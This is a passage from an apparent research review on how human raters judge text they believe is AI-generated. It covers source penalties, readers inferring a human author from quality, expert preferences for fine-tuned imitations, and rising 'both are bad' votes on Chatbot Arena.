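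Readers formed these beliefs themselves instead of being given randomly assigned labels, so the quality of a reply may have influenced their guess about who wrote it. Some replies also looked much more human than others. Readers recognised one therapist's reply 78% of the time and another's only 33% of the time. If the replies that looked human were also better, scores and guesses would be correlated even if readers did not penalise text they believed was AI-generated. The analysis adjusts for the scenario and the real author, but not for the quality of each reply.

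The same thing can happen with a single reply, because people's tastes differ. Suppose 100 people read it. Half like it and rate it 30, while the other half find it flat and rate it 22. Nobody thinks about the author until they guess who wrote it. Then 80% of those who liked it guess "therapist", as do 20% of those who didn't. The average rating is 28.4 among people who guessed "therapist" and 23.6 among those who guessed "ChatGPT". This gap of 4.8 points is slightly larger than the real gap for ChatGPT's replies, even though λ, the source penalty, is zero.

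### Taking a good poem for a human one

Readers make a reverse inference when they guess who wrote a text from how good they think it is. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) looked for this inference in data from Porter and Machery's poetry experiment. Its 696 participants each read ten poems, five by poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson and five by ChatGPT 3.5 in the style of other poets. They rated every poem on 14 qualities using seven-point scales. Some were told that a named poet had written each poem, and others that an AI program had. The remaining 230 were told nothing about the author and, after rating each poem, guessed whether a person or an AI had written it.

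Those 230 readers guessed correctly 47.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues compared each person's ratings with that person's guesses, allowing for how good and how human each poem seemed to everyone, which removes the problem of some poems being better than others. Each extra point a reader gave a poem for quality raised the chance of a "human" guess by 11.5 percentage points. The figure was almost the same for ChatGPT's poems (11.7) and the poets' (11.4), so the link can't come from readers recognising real human poems and admiring them.

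Poems that a participant believed to be human-written scored 0.89 points higher than poems the same participant believed to be AI-generated. The randomly assigned labels made a difference of 0.81 points. There are two reasons to doubt that the penalty for an AI label explains nearly all of the 0.89-point gap, even though the two figures are close.

Readers who guess who wrote a poem may be much less sure than readers who see a label. Suppose that people who guessed "human" and people who guessed "AI" were both 75% sure on average. The probability they gave to a human author would then differ by 0.5 (75% versus 25%), instead of by 1. A penalty of 0.81 points at full certainty would account for about 0.4 points of the 0.89-point gap, leaving more than half unexplained. The human label also named a famous poet, so part of the 0.81 may reflect respect for the poet. Chen and colleagues compare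 the two figures only to give a sense of scale.

Readers who treat quality as a sign of a human author will guess wrong when the AI text seems better to them, as it did in this experiment. They rated ChatGPT's poems 5.30 for quality and the poets' poems 4.18, and they called ChatGPT's poems human more often (61% of the time against 55%). A penalty on suspected AI text would therefore have lowered the human poets' ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's. Each extra rating point was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in "human" guesses, so ChatGPT's lead of 1.12 points should have produced a gap of about 13 percentage points. The actual gap was six, presumably because something other than quality led some readers to recognise ChatGPT's poems as AI-generated.

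### The same link with the questions reversed

Readers may guess who wrote a text before they rate it, even when a study asks for the rating first. Someone can suspect AI in the opening line of a poem, enjoy the poem less and report the suspicion only when asked. In the poetry experiment, the consent form even described the study as being about how people perceive authorship.

*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) reports a Czech experiment by a team that includes some of the researchers behind the Czech feedback experiment. The team gave GPT-4.5 the openings of published poems and asked it to add one stanza to each. Each of 126 participants read 16 stanzas, some by GPT-4.5 and some by the original poets, but never both continuations of the same poem. They guessed who wrote each stanza before rating how much they liked it on a five-point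 scale from 0 to 4.

In the study by Marklová and colleagues, participants guessed authorship correctly 45.8% of the time, and only 40.2% of the time for modern poetry. Their average liking was 2.3 for stanzas they believed to be human and 1.0 for stanzas they believed to be AI-generated. However, stanzas actually written by GPT-4.5 averaged 2.0, while those by the poets averaged 1.4. Marklová and colleagues describe this as an authorship bias, but say they cannot tell from their data whether participants liked stanzas less because they thought AI wrote them, or thought AI wrote them because they disliked them.

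Guesses and liking therefore go together whichever question comes first. Chen and colleagues also cite a picture experiment in which Chamberlain and colleagues randomised the order of the questions for 65 people and found that it made no difference. That result doesn't favour either explanation, since people can form both opinions before answering any question. We would also expect it if people just want their answers to be consistent, and so avoid calling the same poem beautiful and machine-made. Or some third impression, such as a sense that the author meant something, may make people both like a text more and think a human wrote it.

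A much larger dataset provides a little more evidence. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten judged whether 50 pictures were human-made or AI-generated and then named their favourite. The 9,152 people who judged their own favourite were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call it human-made than their other answers and other people's answers about that picture would predict.

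The link was strongest, at 24.8 points, among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, which is what a source penalty would produce. But it was still 16.6 points among those with the highest opinion. They have less reason to mark AI art down, so reverse inference or one of the other explanations probably accounts for a good part of the link. This is uncertain because they might still value human work more, and because the test asked for opinions of AI art only at the end.

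Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether people treat their enjoyment of a work as evidence of a human author, or enjoy it less because they suspect AI. People in a good mood say they are happier with their lives, unless something reminds them of the reason for their mood. Researchers could likewise put people in a good mood for a reason unrelated to the work and remind only some of them of that reason. The reminder should weaken the link between liking and "human" guesses if the first explanation is right, and change it little if the second is.

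### A gap too large for the penalty

Some of these gaps are too large for a source penalty of the usual size to produce. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) showed 43 Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists pairs of answers to letters from a newspaper advice column, one by the newspaper's expert and one by a GPT-4 chatbot. The clinicians guessed the source correctly 45% of the time. When they believed that an expert had written an answer, they preferred it 94% of the time.

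If the two answers in each pair were equally good and the clinicians were certain of their guesses, λ would have to be about 2.7 for a penalty alone to produce 94%. It would have to be larger still if the clinicians were unsure, as their accuracy suggests they should have been. Experiments that randomly assigned labels gave values between about 0.3 and 0.8 for people. Clinicians may well resent AI advice more than online workers resent AI summaries, but a penalty more than three times the largest of those estimates is hard to believe. A simpler explanation is that many clinicians decided which answer was better and assumed the expert had written it.

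The individual ratings fit that account, though they don't prove it. Answers that clinicians attributed to an expert averaged 4.12 out of 5 for emotional empathy, compared with 2.42 for those they attributed to AI. The gap was much smaller for scientific quality, at 3.75 against 2.93. If people think of machines as knowledgeable but unfeeling, a cold answer will suggest AI more strongly than an inaccurate one. The same belief could also make a warm answer seem fake once the reader suspects AI, so any penalty for suspected AI authorship might also be larger for empathy than for scientific quality.

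### Do people suspect AI when nobody mentions it?

All these studies prompted participants to think about authorship. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested what happens when nobody raises the subject. In November 2024 they asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email, always written by ChatGPT, was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny's job, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague.

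After reading the email, participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence. A randomly chosen quarter went straight to the ratings. The others first read a short description of AI chatbots and then one of three statements about how Alex had written the email. The table shows the average impression of Alex on a standardised scale, where 0 is roughly the overall average.

| What participants read about the author | Impression of Alex |
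|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| It could be Alex or a chatbot | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers who were told nothing about who wrote the text rated Alex as highly as readers who were told that Alex had written every word. If impressions fall in proportion to suspicion, the readers who were told nothing put the chance of AI use at no more than about 6% on average, given the margin of error. Yet 46% of the sample said they had used a chatbot in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to someone.

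*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a second experiment, with 654 people seven months later, gave the same result for text messages, a dating profile and a social media post. Heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than other people, though Zhu and Molnar had expected them to be. Molnar writes in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day also assumed that a person had written the message. When they learned that AI had written it, they penalised the sender slightly less than other people did.

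In other studies, too, few readers suspected AI on their own. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants compared passages of moral reasoning by humans and AI without knowing that AI was involved. When the researchers asked who had written the passages, only seven people, or 2.5%, guessed that AI had written some. Most thought undergraduates had written them. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that readers of professional-quality health messages didn't suspect AI when nobody disclosed it.

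These findings complicate the idea that learning to recognise AI text raises k, the amount by which stylistic signature increases a reader's source belief, because a reader must both know the signs and think to look for them. Some frequent users of AI can recognise AI text almost perfectly when asked, but they may not check every email for it. Teaching raters the signs might therefore change their ratings very little if they never wonder who wrote the text.

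Paid raters probably do wonder whether a model wrote a text, because their work is about AI and many of them know that a model wrote at least some of what they read. Molnar told Dolan that university teachers have become so vigilant about AI that some see it in writing that may be entirely human. He also said that he and Zhu are testing whether high-stakes evaluation triggers such suspicion. Annotators seem more likely to resemble these teachers than someone reading a thank-you note.

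The size of the penalty in these emails shouldn't be applied to raters, however, because participants were judging Alex. Many thought that letting a chatbot write a personal message was lazy or insincere. Molnar stresses that the experiments measured opinions of the sender, not the text. A rater comparing two anonymous answers isn't judging a friend. On the other hand, Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may give a sender the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation would have bad social consequences, and this reason doesn't apply to a rater of anonymous answers.

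### Reviewers who blame AI

Some Amazon reviewers allege, without being asked, that a book was written by AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 reviews that gave bestsellers three stars or fewer, collected in early 2026. An AI model scored how prominently each review alleged AI authorship, and 38 reviews (4.4%) passed the study's threshold. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the other seven categories, which included computer security and gardening.

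In reviews that alleged AI authorship, readers complained more about shallow content (by 0.90 standard deviations) and poor presentation than in other critical reviews, and less about things like misleading titles. So the suspicion accompanies disappointment with the writing in particular, not just any bad experience with a purchase.

AI cannot have caused the disappointment in at least two cases, because the books came out before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer in 2024 called most of a 2018 book AI-generated, and another in 2025 wrote that a 2019 book read as if copied from ChatGPT. These reviewers probably disliked the writing first and then blamed AI, though the mistaken belief may have lowered their opinion further. Other reviewers cited bad grammar as evidence of AI, whereas the frequent AI users in the study by Russell and colleagues looked for flawless grammar. Some readers seem to use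 "AI-generated" as a general term for bad writing.

Disappointed readers were also more likely to allege AI authorship when the book was about AI. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also made this allegation, compared with 4.4% of those for history, self-help and gardening books. Reading about AI may prompt readers to consider AI authorship, which would fit Zhu and Molnar's finding that people rarely think of it unprompted. But books about AI may also be written by AI more often. Self-published books attracted more suspicion than those from established publishers, and the two most-accused books about generative AI were self-published.

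The reviews can't show how often suspecting AI leads to a low rating, because the study looked for accusations only in low-star reviews. A reader who suspected AI but still gave the book five stars would not be counted. The study also used the reviews Amazon listed as most helpful, so it describes the most visible criticism rather than the opinions of readers in general.

### Asking raters to guess

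The correlation between readers' guesses and their ratings can sometimes set a rough upper limit on the source penalty, which is how much raters mark a text down because they think AI wrote it. If raters also take good writing as a sign of a human author, that adds to the correlation, so the penalty must be smaller than the raw gap in ratings between texts they guess are human and texts they guess are AI. A weak correlation among such raters would therefore be good evidence against a large penalty.

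That limit becomes unreliable once raters learn that AI text is often polished. They may then take fluent writing as a sign of AI, and this reverse inference would push the correlation the other way and could hide a real penalty. Two groups of raters with the same λ could produce quite different correlations because one associates AI with clumsy prose and the other with smooth prose. A change in the correlation after training would not by itself show that the penalty had changed.

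Guesses are more useful for finding out which texts would lose marks if readers penalised writing they believed was AI-generated. In the therapy experiment, readers mistook therapists' replies for ChatGPT's 44% of the time, so the therapists' replies would have lost marks too.

Collecting guesses can also create the suspicion that a researcher wants to measure. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, raising the possibility of AI without telling participants anything definite about the email lowered impressions of Alex from 0.43 to 0.13, about half a standard deviation. That drop is more than twice the average effect of telling participants a study's hypothesis. Some of it may be a demand effect, since people who read about chatbots just before rating Alex could guess what the study was about.

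Placing the authorship question after the rating protects only the first rating. Participants in the therapy experiment guessed after each of a series of scenarios, so from the second onwards they knew the question was coming. Researchers could analyse the first rating separately, as long as the recruitment advert and consent form had not mentioned AI.

The wording of a question about authorship can also affect raters' preferences. A general reminder that AI may be involved won't necessarily affect a choice between two equally suspicious answers. But asking which of the two an AI wrote makes raters look for a difference and pick one as more suspicious. They could then penalise that answer even if a model had written both. To measure this, a researcher could ask a random half of raters this question and never mention authorship to the rest, then compare the two groups' preferences on the same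 pairs.

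## Expert readers and AI prose with its habits removed

If raters mark AI text down because they recognise it, they should stop once it no longer reads like AI. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* comes close to testing this. The researchers had writers and AI models imitate 50 celebrated authors, and readers trained in creative writing clearly preferred the human imitations. They then trained a model on individual authors' books. An AI detector rarely identified the resulting prose as AI-generated, and the same readers preferred it to the human imitations. The first AI texts may have lost because of their recognisable style, but the training also made the imitations better, so the style may have mattered less than this result suggests.

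### How the experiment worked

Twenty-eight writers took part, nearly all of them students or graduates of American master's programmes in creative writing. For each author they imitated, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of another passage. They then wrote their own version of that passage in up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, for $75 a text. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and paired each of the 150 human texts with one of the resulting "prompted" AI texts.

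The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, training it further on that author's books. They split the books into passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to turn the summaries back into the passages. They excluded from training the passage that the model would later have to imitate. Each of the 30 models wrote one text, which the researchers paired with all three human texts for that author.

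The 28 writers then acted as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers from Prolific. In one task, they chose the better-written text of a pair. In the other, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the text closer to it in style. The screen did not show who had written each text. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair in each task, making 10,920 judgments.

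### A preference that reversed

The researchers report the results as odds ratios, which are the odds of choosing the AI text divided by the odds of choosing the human text. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means a preference for the human text.

These odds ratios make the preference look stronger than the vote counts do. Readers had to choose one text or the other, so the odds for the human text are the reciprocal of the odds for the AI text, and dividing one by the other squares the odds. Experts chose the fine-tuned text for style 74% of the time, which is odds of 2.86, and squaring that gives about 8.2. An odds ratio of 8 therefore means fewer than three votes for the AI text to every vote against it.

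| Readers and question | Chose prompted AI text | Odds ratio | Chose fine-tuned AI text | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 29% | 0.16 | 74% | 8.16 |
| Experts, quality | 27% | 0.13 | 58% | 1.87 |
| General readers, style | 51% | 1.06 | 80% | 16.65 |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 1.82 | 70% | 5.42 |

Experts preferred the human text to prompted AI text by about five votes to two. They preferred fine-tuned AI text to the human text, strongly for style but only modestly for quality. General readers never preferred the human text on either question, and they favoured fine-tuned AI text by a wider margin than the experts did. The figures for prompted text are averages across the three models.

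*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) is a companion paper with the same experts and a smaller group of general readers. It reports that experts preferred the human text for quality in 82.7% of prompted pairs, compared with 73% of individual votes. The 82.7% is based only on the majority verdict for each pair, so a 2–1 split counts the same as a unanimous decision.

### What the detector scores add

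Pangram, a commercial AI detector, scores each text from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.9, it flagged 97% of the prompted AI texts, one of the 30 fine-tuned texts (3%), and none of the human texts. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted texts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

In the prompted pairs, texts with higher scores did worse with experts on both quality and style. Going from a score of 0 to 1 cut the odds by a factor of 7.5 on quality and 6.3 on style. General readers favoured higher-scoring texts on quality and didn't penalise them on style.

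This result adds little separate evidence that experts penalise recognisable AI text, because it is nearly the same as the previous one. Almost every human text scored close to 0 and almost every prompted AI text close to 1, so moving up the whole scale amounts to swapping the human text for the AI one. The experts' odds ratio for style was 0.157, and its inverse, 6.4, is close to 6.3. To show that recognisability itself mattered, the researchers would need AI texts with a wide range of scores, but very few of theirs scored near the middle.

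The differences between the three models suggest that something other than detectability affected the experts' choices. Experts chose Claude's prompted texts for quality 43% of the time, but GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time. The detector Pangram missed no more than about five of the 150 prompted texts, so it must have flagged at least 90% of Claude's. If detectability had determined the experts' choices, Claude should have done about as badly as the other two. These readers may have been less able than Pangram to recognise Claude's habits, but in that case Pangram's score is a poor proxy for what they believed about a text's source.

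The evidence from the fine-tuned texts is also inconclusive. The researchers found that fine-tuning weakened the link between detectability and rejection, but so few of these texts had high scores that the link is hard to estimate. For a fine-tuned text scoring 0.9, the model's estimate of the chance that an expert would prefer it for quality ranges from 37% to 89%.

### How much clichés explain

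The researchers also looked for features that might connect the detector's scores to the experts' choices, and the main one was cliché density, the percentage of a text's words that are inside clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed candidate phrases, and a phrase counted only if two of the researchers separately marked it as a cliché. Cliché density had a correlation of 0.60 with Pangram's score.

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables runs through a third. They identified which features of a text predicted its Pangram score, then added those features to the model that predicted experts' choices from the score, to see how much of the score's apparent effect the features accounted for. For prompted texts, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the effect, and three features together accounted for 25.4%. For fine-tuned texts, cliché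 density accounted for 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

In the analysis, about a sixth of the association between AI-like text and rejection by experts overlaps with clichés. About three-quarters remains after accounting for all three features, and a source penalty is only one of many things that could contribute to that remainder. The term "mediation" is slightly misleading here because it suggests a chain of causes. Readers never saw the detector's score, and the score didn't put any clichés into the text.

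The sixth that clichés explain is not evidence of a source penalty either. Gemini's imitation of Junot Díaz describes remorse as "a suffocating blanket". An expert who dislikes that phrase may be thinking of chatbots, or may just be tired of it. The first reaction belongs to λ (the source penalty) and the second to τ (style taste), or to q (content quality) if a cliché counts as a plain fault of writing.

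The experts' explanations support the second reading. Every reader had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers published six explanations from experts who had rejected a prompted text. In them, the experts complained of overwrought metaphors, sentimentality and endings that spell everything out. Two experts separately objected to the same comparison with a spaghetti noodle. None of the six explanations mentions AI, but this is weak evidence because the instructions asked for reasons based on the text.

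The experts' agreement with one another is a little more informative. The researchers measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On quality, kappa rose from 0.41 for the prompted pairs to 0.67 for the fine-tuned pairs, where there were far fewer signs of AI to spot. On style, it slipped from 0.58 to 0.54. If the experts had agreed about the prompted pairs mainly because they could all spot the AI text, they should have agreed less about the fine-tuned pairs. The rise on quality suggests that they shared literary standards that didn't depend on identifying a machine.

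### Fine-tuning changed more than the signature

The study is not a good test of the signature, because removing the clichés was not the only change. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, fine-tuning also gave the models, on average, 583 times as much of each author's text as the prompts did. The human writers had only the 20 sample passages and whatever they already knew. The researchers also regenerated any fine-tuned text that left out part of the required content, and had GPT-4o correct its grammar and inconsistencies.

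Fine-tuning produced a different kind of prose. Like Díaz's own writing, the fine-tuned imitation of Díaz is full of Spanish slang, bracketed asides and sentence fragments, and all three experts preferred it to the human version for style. Experts who preferred a fine-tuned imitation of Tony Tulathimutte praised its narrative voice and internet slang. Removing clichés from a text does not necessarily add these qualities.

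General readers provide a rough check. The AI's share of their votes on style rose from 51% to 80%. They didn't penalise detectable text, so removing the AI signature should explain little of that rise, and most of it must come from better imitation.

The same comparison gives a rough idea of how much of the experts' shift a penalty could explain. GPT-4o alone is the fairest baseline because the fine-tuned models were all versions of it. With fine-tuning, its share of general readers' votes on quality rose from 62% to 70%, a gain of about 0.35 in log odds. Its share of experts' votes rose from 19% to 58%, a gain of about 1.74. If both groups valued the better prose equally, about 1.4 of the experts' gain is specific to them.

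A source penalty could account for all of that only if λ were at least 1.4, even if experts had been certain that the prompted texts were AI-written and had no suspicion at all of the fine-tuned ones. Experiments with randomly assigned labels put λ between about 0.3 and 0.8. Writers may well feel more strongly about AI than other people do. But experts also probably noticed improvements that general readers missed or didn't care about, and each such improvement reduces what the penalty has to explain. (The prompted texts covered 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones 30, so these figures are approximate in any case.)

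The researchers suspect that experts did react to "AI-ness". They point out that experts' verdicts on style and quality had a correlation of 0.64 for prompted texts and 0.39 for fine-tuned texts. Among general readers, the correlation fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. Experts who recognise a text as AI-generated might mark it down on both style and quality, which would strengthen the correlation. But texts that are worse in both respects would also have this effect.

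### Did the experts suspect AI?

Neither paper reports asking the experts which text they thought was AI-written, which would be needed for a direct answer. On the evaluation screens, the experts were asked only for a preference and a reason. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say they never told participants during the study whether any text was human or AI. But the experts had some reason to wonder, because they were working for AI researchers, and that affiliation had discouraged some other writers from taking part.

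A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the 28 writers took part in hour-long interviews. Each received 15 pairs in which the judge had preferred the AI text. In ten pairs, another judge had preferred it to the writer's own work, and in the other five, the writer had chosen it over a colleague's. The interviewer then asked how they felt about these choices.

Their answers show that at least some of them believed they could recognise AI text and wanted to avoid choosing it, both of which a source penalty requires. One said, "you want to always be picking the person", and was more disappointed by their own choices of AI text than by other people's. Another, who often edits school essays, claimed to be good at spotting AI-generated ones and didn't usually enjoy AI writing. A third was horrified because they had expected to be better at telling the difference.

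However, the AI had won all 15 pairs discussed in the interviews. If experts marked down the texts they recognised, those texts would mostly be in the pairs the AI lost, which the interviews didn't cover. It would have been more useful to show writers the prompted texts they had rejected and ask whether they had suspected AI, although their answers would still be unreliable weeks later.

The interviews were also close to a labelling experiment, because the writers had judged a text without knowing its source and were then told it. One writer then doubted their own standard, saying they had looked mainly for readability and might have picked the easier text over the more unusual one. Learning the source may have lowered the writer's opinion of the text, or the writer may have had a fair second thought. If the writers had rated each text again after the reveal, the ratings would have shown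 whether their opinion of it had fallen, and by how much.

### When "kitsch" is an insult and when it isn't

The experts' verdict may have depended less on whether they noticed the AI's habits than on whether they considered them faults. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) provides a second case. Kitsch is a mostly rude word for art that aims at mass appeal, such as garden gnomes or very sentimental songs. Klinge and colleagues argue that language models produce it because training them to predict the next word favours conventional phrasing, and RLHF rewards whatever most people like.

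The test of whether readers agree used ten short stories that had won places in a fiction competition. GPT-4o summarised each story in a one-sentence premise, then wrote a new story of the same length from it. Readers on Prolific, who didn't know where the stories came from, chose the kitschier story in each pair. In a pilot study with 60 people, the votes split almost evenly, but only because people meant different things by "kitschy".

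In the main study, 101 people first picked the definition they agreed with most from a list of four. They then said which story in each pair was kitschier and which they enjoyed more. The last two columns of the table show how likely they were to enjoy the AI story more, depending on which story they had called kitschier.

| Chosen definition of kitsch | Called the AI story kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more, having called the human story kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more, having called the AI story kitschier |
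|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to read and understand | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Niche taste | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Readers who thought of kitsch as emotional or easy writing usually found more of it in the AI story, and they tended to enjoy the story more when they did, so τ seems to be positive for them. Readers who thought of kitsch as bad art mostly gave the label to the human story. Yet all four groups enjoyed the AI stories about equally often, in 67% of ratings overall. The groups therefore disagreed much more about whether to call the AI's style kitsch than about whether they liked the AI stories.

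The "bad art" definition included stories that are not enjoyable, so readers who used it could hardly call a story kitsch and also prefer it. This makes the huge swing in that row less impressive. Readers also chose their definitions rather than being assigned them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Klinge and colleagues therefore can't show that teaching someone a harsher meaning of "kitsch" would change which story they enjoy.

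Still, the experts and general readers in the imitation study seem to have differed in a similar way. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers praised texts that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose own sentences are famously long. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and looked for a distinctive voice and precise detail. Even without thinking about AI, both groups may have noticed the same smoothness in the prompted AI texts, with general readers counting it as a merit and experts as a fault.

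## Chatbot Arena: harsher votes on unchanged models

Readers who see the same smooth prose month after month may also change their minds about it. Testing this requires material that stays the same while people keep judging it. Chatbot Arena provided something close to this, because its visitors voted on some unchanged AI models for months, and on a few for more than a year.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose one of two answers, call a tie or vote "both are bad" before they see the models' names. They don't know which model wrote each answer, but they know a model did, since they came to the site to compare chatbots.

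In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's public log to examine the common complaint that AI assistants get worse after release. They found that voters grew harsher towards models that hadn't changed. This looks like rater drift, a change over time in the standard raters apply to unchanged material.

### Comparing each pair of models with itself

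The researchers kept only votes between two "frozen" models. These were either dated versions that companies promise not to alter, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314, or models whose developers had published the finished network for anyone to run. The researchers excluded model names that could refer to a newer model from one month to the next. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024.

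The overall share of "both are bad" votes would be misleading, because the mix of models changed. Suppose voters reject both answers 30% of the time for a weak pair and 10% of the time for a strong one. If the site shows the weak pair less often each month, the overall share falls even though nobody's standards have moved. Chen and colleagues therefore gave every pair its own baseline:

chance of "both are bad" = baseline for the pair + β × months since May 2023

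Only changes within a pair affect β, which was estimated at 1.71 percentage points a month, give or take about 0.35. The average share was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The table shows how the estimate changes with the votes included.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
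| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Pairs with votes spanning at least six months | 1.10 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |
| Easy English prompts | 1.30 |
| Prompts that recur often | 1.61, may be chance |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Models with published weights | 2.12 |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
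| Within periods between interface changes | 1.03 |

The direction of the trend is more certain than its size. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so the estimate is pieced together from many short periods. The few pairs that lasted at least six months show a slower rise.

### Voters, prompts, servers and buttons

The trend also appeared among 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, so a change in who was voting, such as enthusiasts coming first and sceptics later, is unlikely to explain all of it. (The log identifies voters by network address, so a household or a university may count as one person.) The later newcomers arrived, the more likely they were to reject both answers on their first recorded vote, so they presumably already had the higher standard when they arrived.

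People may also have asked harder questions. A language model tagged each prompt in the log for difficulty, using the same criteria throughout. Adjusting for these tags, language and the presence of code or maths lowered the estimate only from 1.71 to 1.63. Prompts that recur often come closest to a repeat of the same question, but their margin of error is too wide to rule out no change. Voters might also have learned which questions models tend to get wrong, which general difficulty tags could miss.

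A company can give an unchanged model new hidden instructions, which would often alter how much it writes. The researchers therefore checked models whose answers stayed about the same length, and the rise was still 1.16 points a month. They also looked at the 56 changes to the voting page's code. Jumps in rejections around the 11 major changes averaged 1.6 points in size, the same as around dates when nothing major had changed.

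None of these checks is airtight, but a trend that survives all of them most likely comes from the voters.

### Adaptation level

Chen and colleagues explain the trend with psychologist Harry Helson's idea of adaptation level. People judge a thing against a reference point formed from everything of its kind they have experienced. As other products of that kind improve, the reference point rises and an unchanged product seems worse.

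Votes across the whole site fit this idea. A model drawn from the battles of August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters chose "both are bad" about as often as before, in 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

If voters judge answers against a standard built from long experience, one more strong answer should barely change it. Chen and colleagues could test this because the site chooses which models a voter sees. Voters who had just seen a stronger model were no harsher on their next vote. This fits a standard that changes slowly, but the researchers did not know what other AI each voter had used. The average strength of the site's models also rose almost in a straight line over time (a correlation of 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as weariness with AI prose,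 would fit the data equally well.

### More rejections, the same preferences

A voter who chooses "both are bad" is making an absolute judgment, comparing the answers with a standard held in mind. Choosing the better answer is a relative judgment between two answers on the screen. Psychologists have long found relative judgments more stable, and the Arena votes follow that pattern.

As "both are bad" votes increased, votes for one answer or the other fell, while ties stayed flat. In 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model won about 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. Its share could have changed by no more than about 1.9 points in either direction over the period, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023, falling by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were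 few votes on a small set of early models.

Even when voters' preference between two models is stable, the gap between them on the leaderboard can narrow if fewer votes pick a winner. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach as treating each battle like a chess match, and chess rankings count a draw as half a win for each side. Chen and colleagues counted "both are bad" votes this way in their own ratings. Suppose the share of votes that pick a winner falls from 71% to 56%, roughly what happened in 2024, and the stronger model keeps winning 66.5% of those votes. Its score, including half-wins, then falls from about 61.7% to 59.2%. On the rating scale used in chess, its lead shrinks from about 83 points to 65, but the order stays the same.

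### Frozen reference models

Of the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes spread over four months or more, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. A company watching only its own model's rejections would have concluded that the model had got worse.

Chen and colleagues corrected for this by using the other frozen models as a reference. For each of the 18 models, they measured the monthly drift in pairs that did not include that model and subtracted it from the model's own results. If rejections of a model rose by five points and rejections in the reference pairs rose by four, the corrected rise would be one point. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, although three models still had a significant rise and one a significant fall.

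The correction works whatever the cause of the shared drift, so it can't identify the cause. It also needs old models to stay in use, but according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site may retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, used a weaker anchor when it compared scores over time, fixing the score of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. This keeps the gaps between models comparable, but if voters came to dislike every model a little more, the gaps and therefore the scores would stay the same.

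### Could weariness with AI style explain the rise?

It could, but this is an inference. Chen and colleagues did not study style, and the log they used contains no prompts or answers.

Suppose that voters take an amount d off every answer because it reads like AI. If r is again the threshold that an answer must reach, they reject both when

max(q_A − d, q_B − d) < r

which is the same as

max(q_A, q_B) < r + d

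A penalty of d on all AI text therefore produces the same rejections as a standard that has risen by d, or as closer scrutiny that finds an extra d worth of flaws in every answer. In each case d cancels out of the choice between A and B, so voters' preferences stay the same, and all three explanations fit the results.

Arena voters already know that AI wrote both answers, so learning the signs of AI text can't make them surer of the source. For the penalty d to grow, voters would have to think less of AI writing in general (a higher source penalty, λ) or tire of particular habits in it (a lower style taste, τ).

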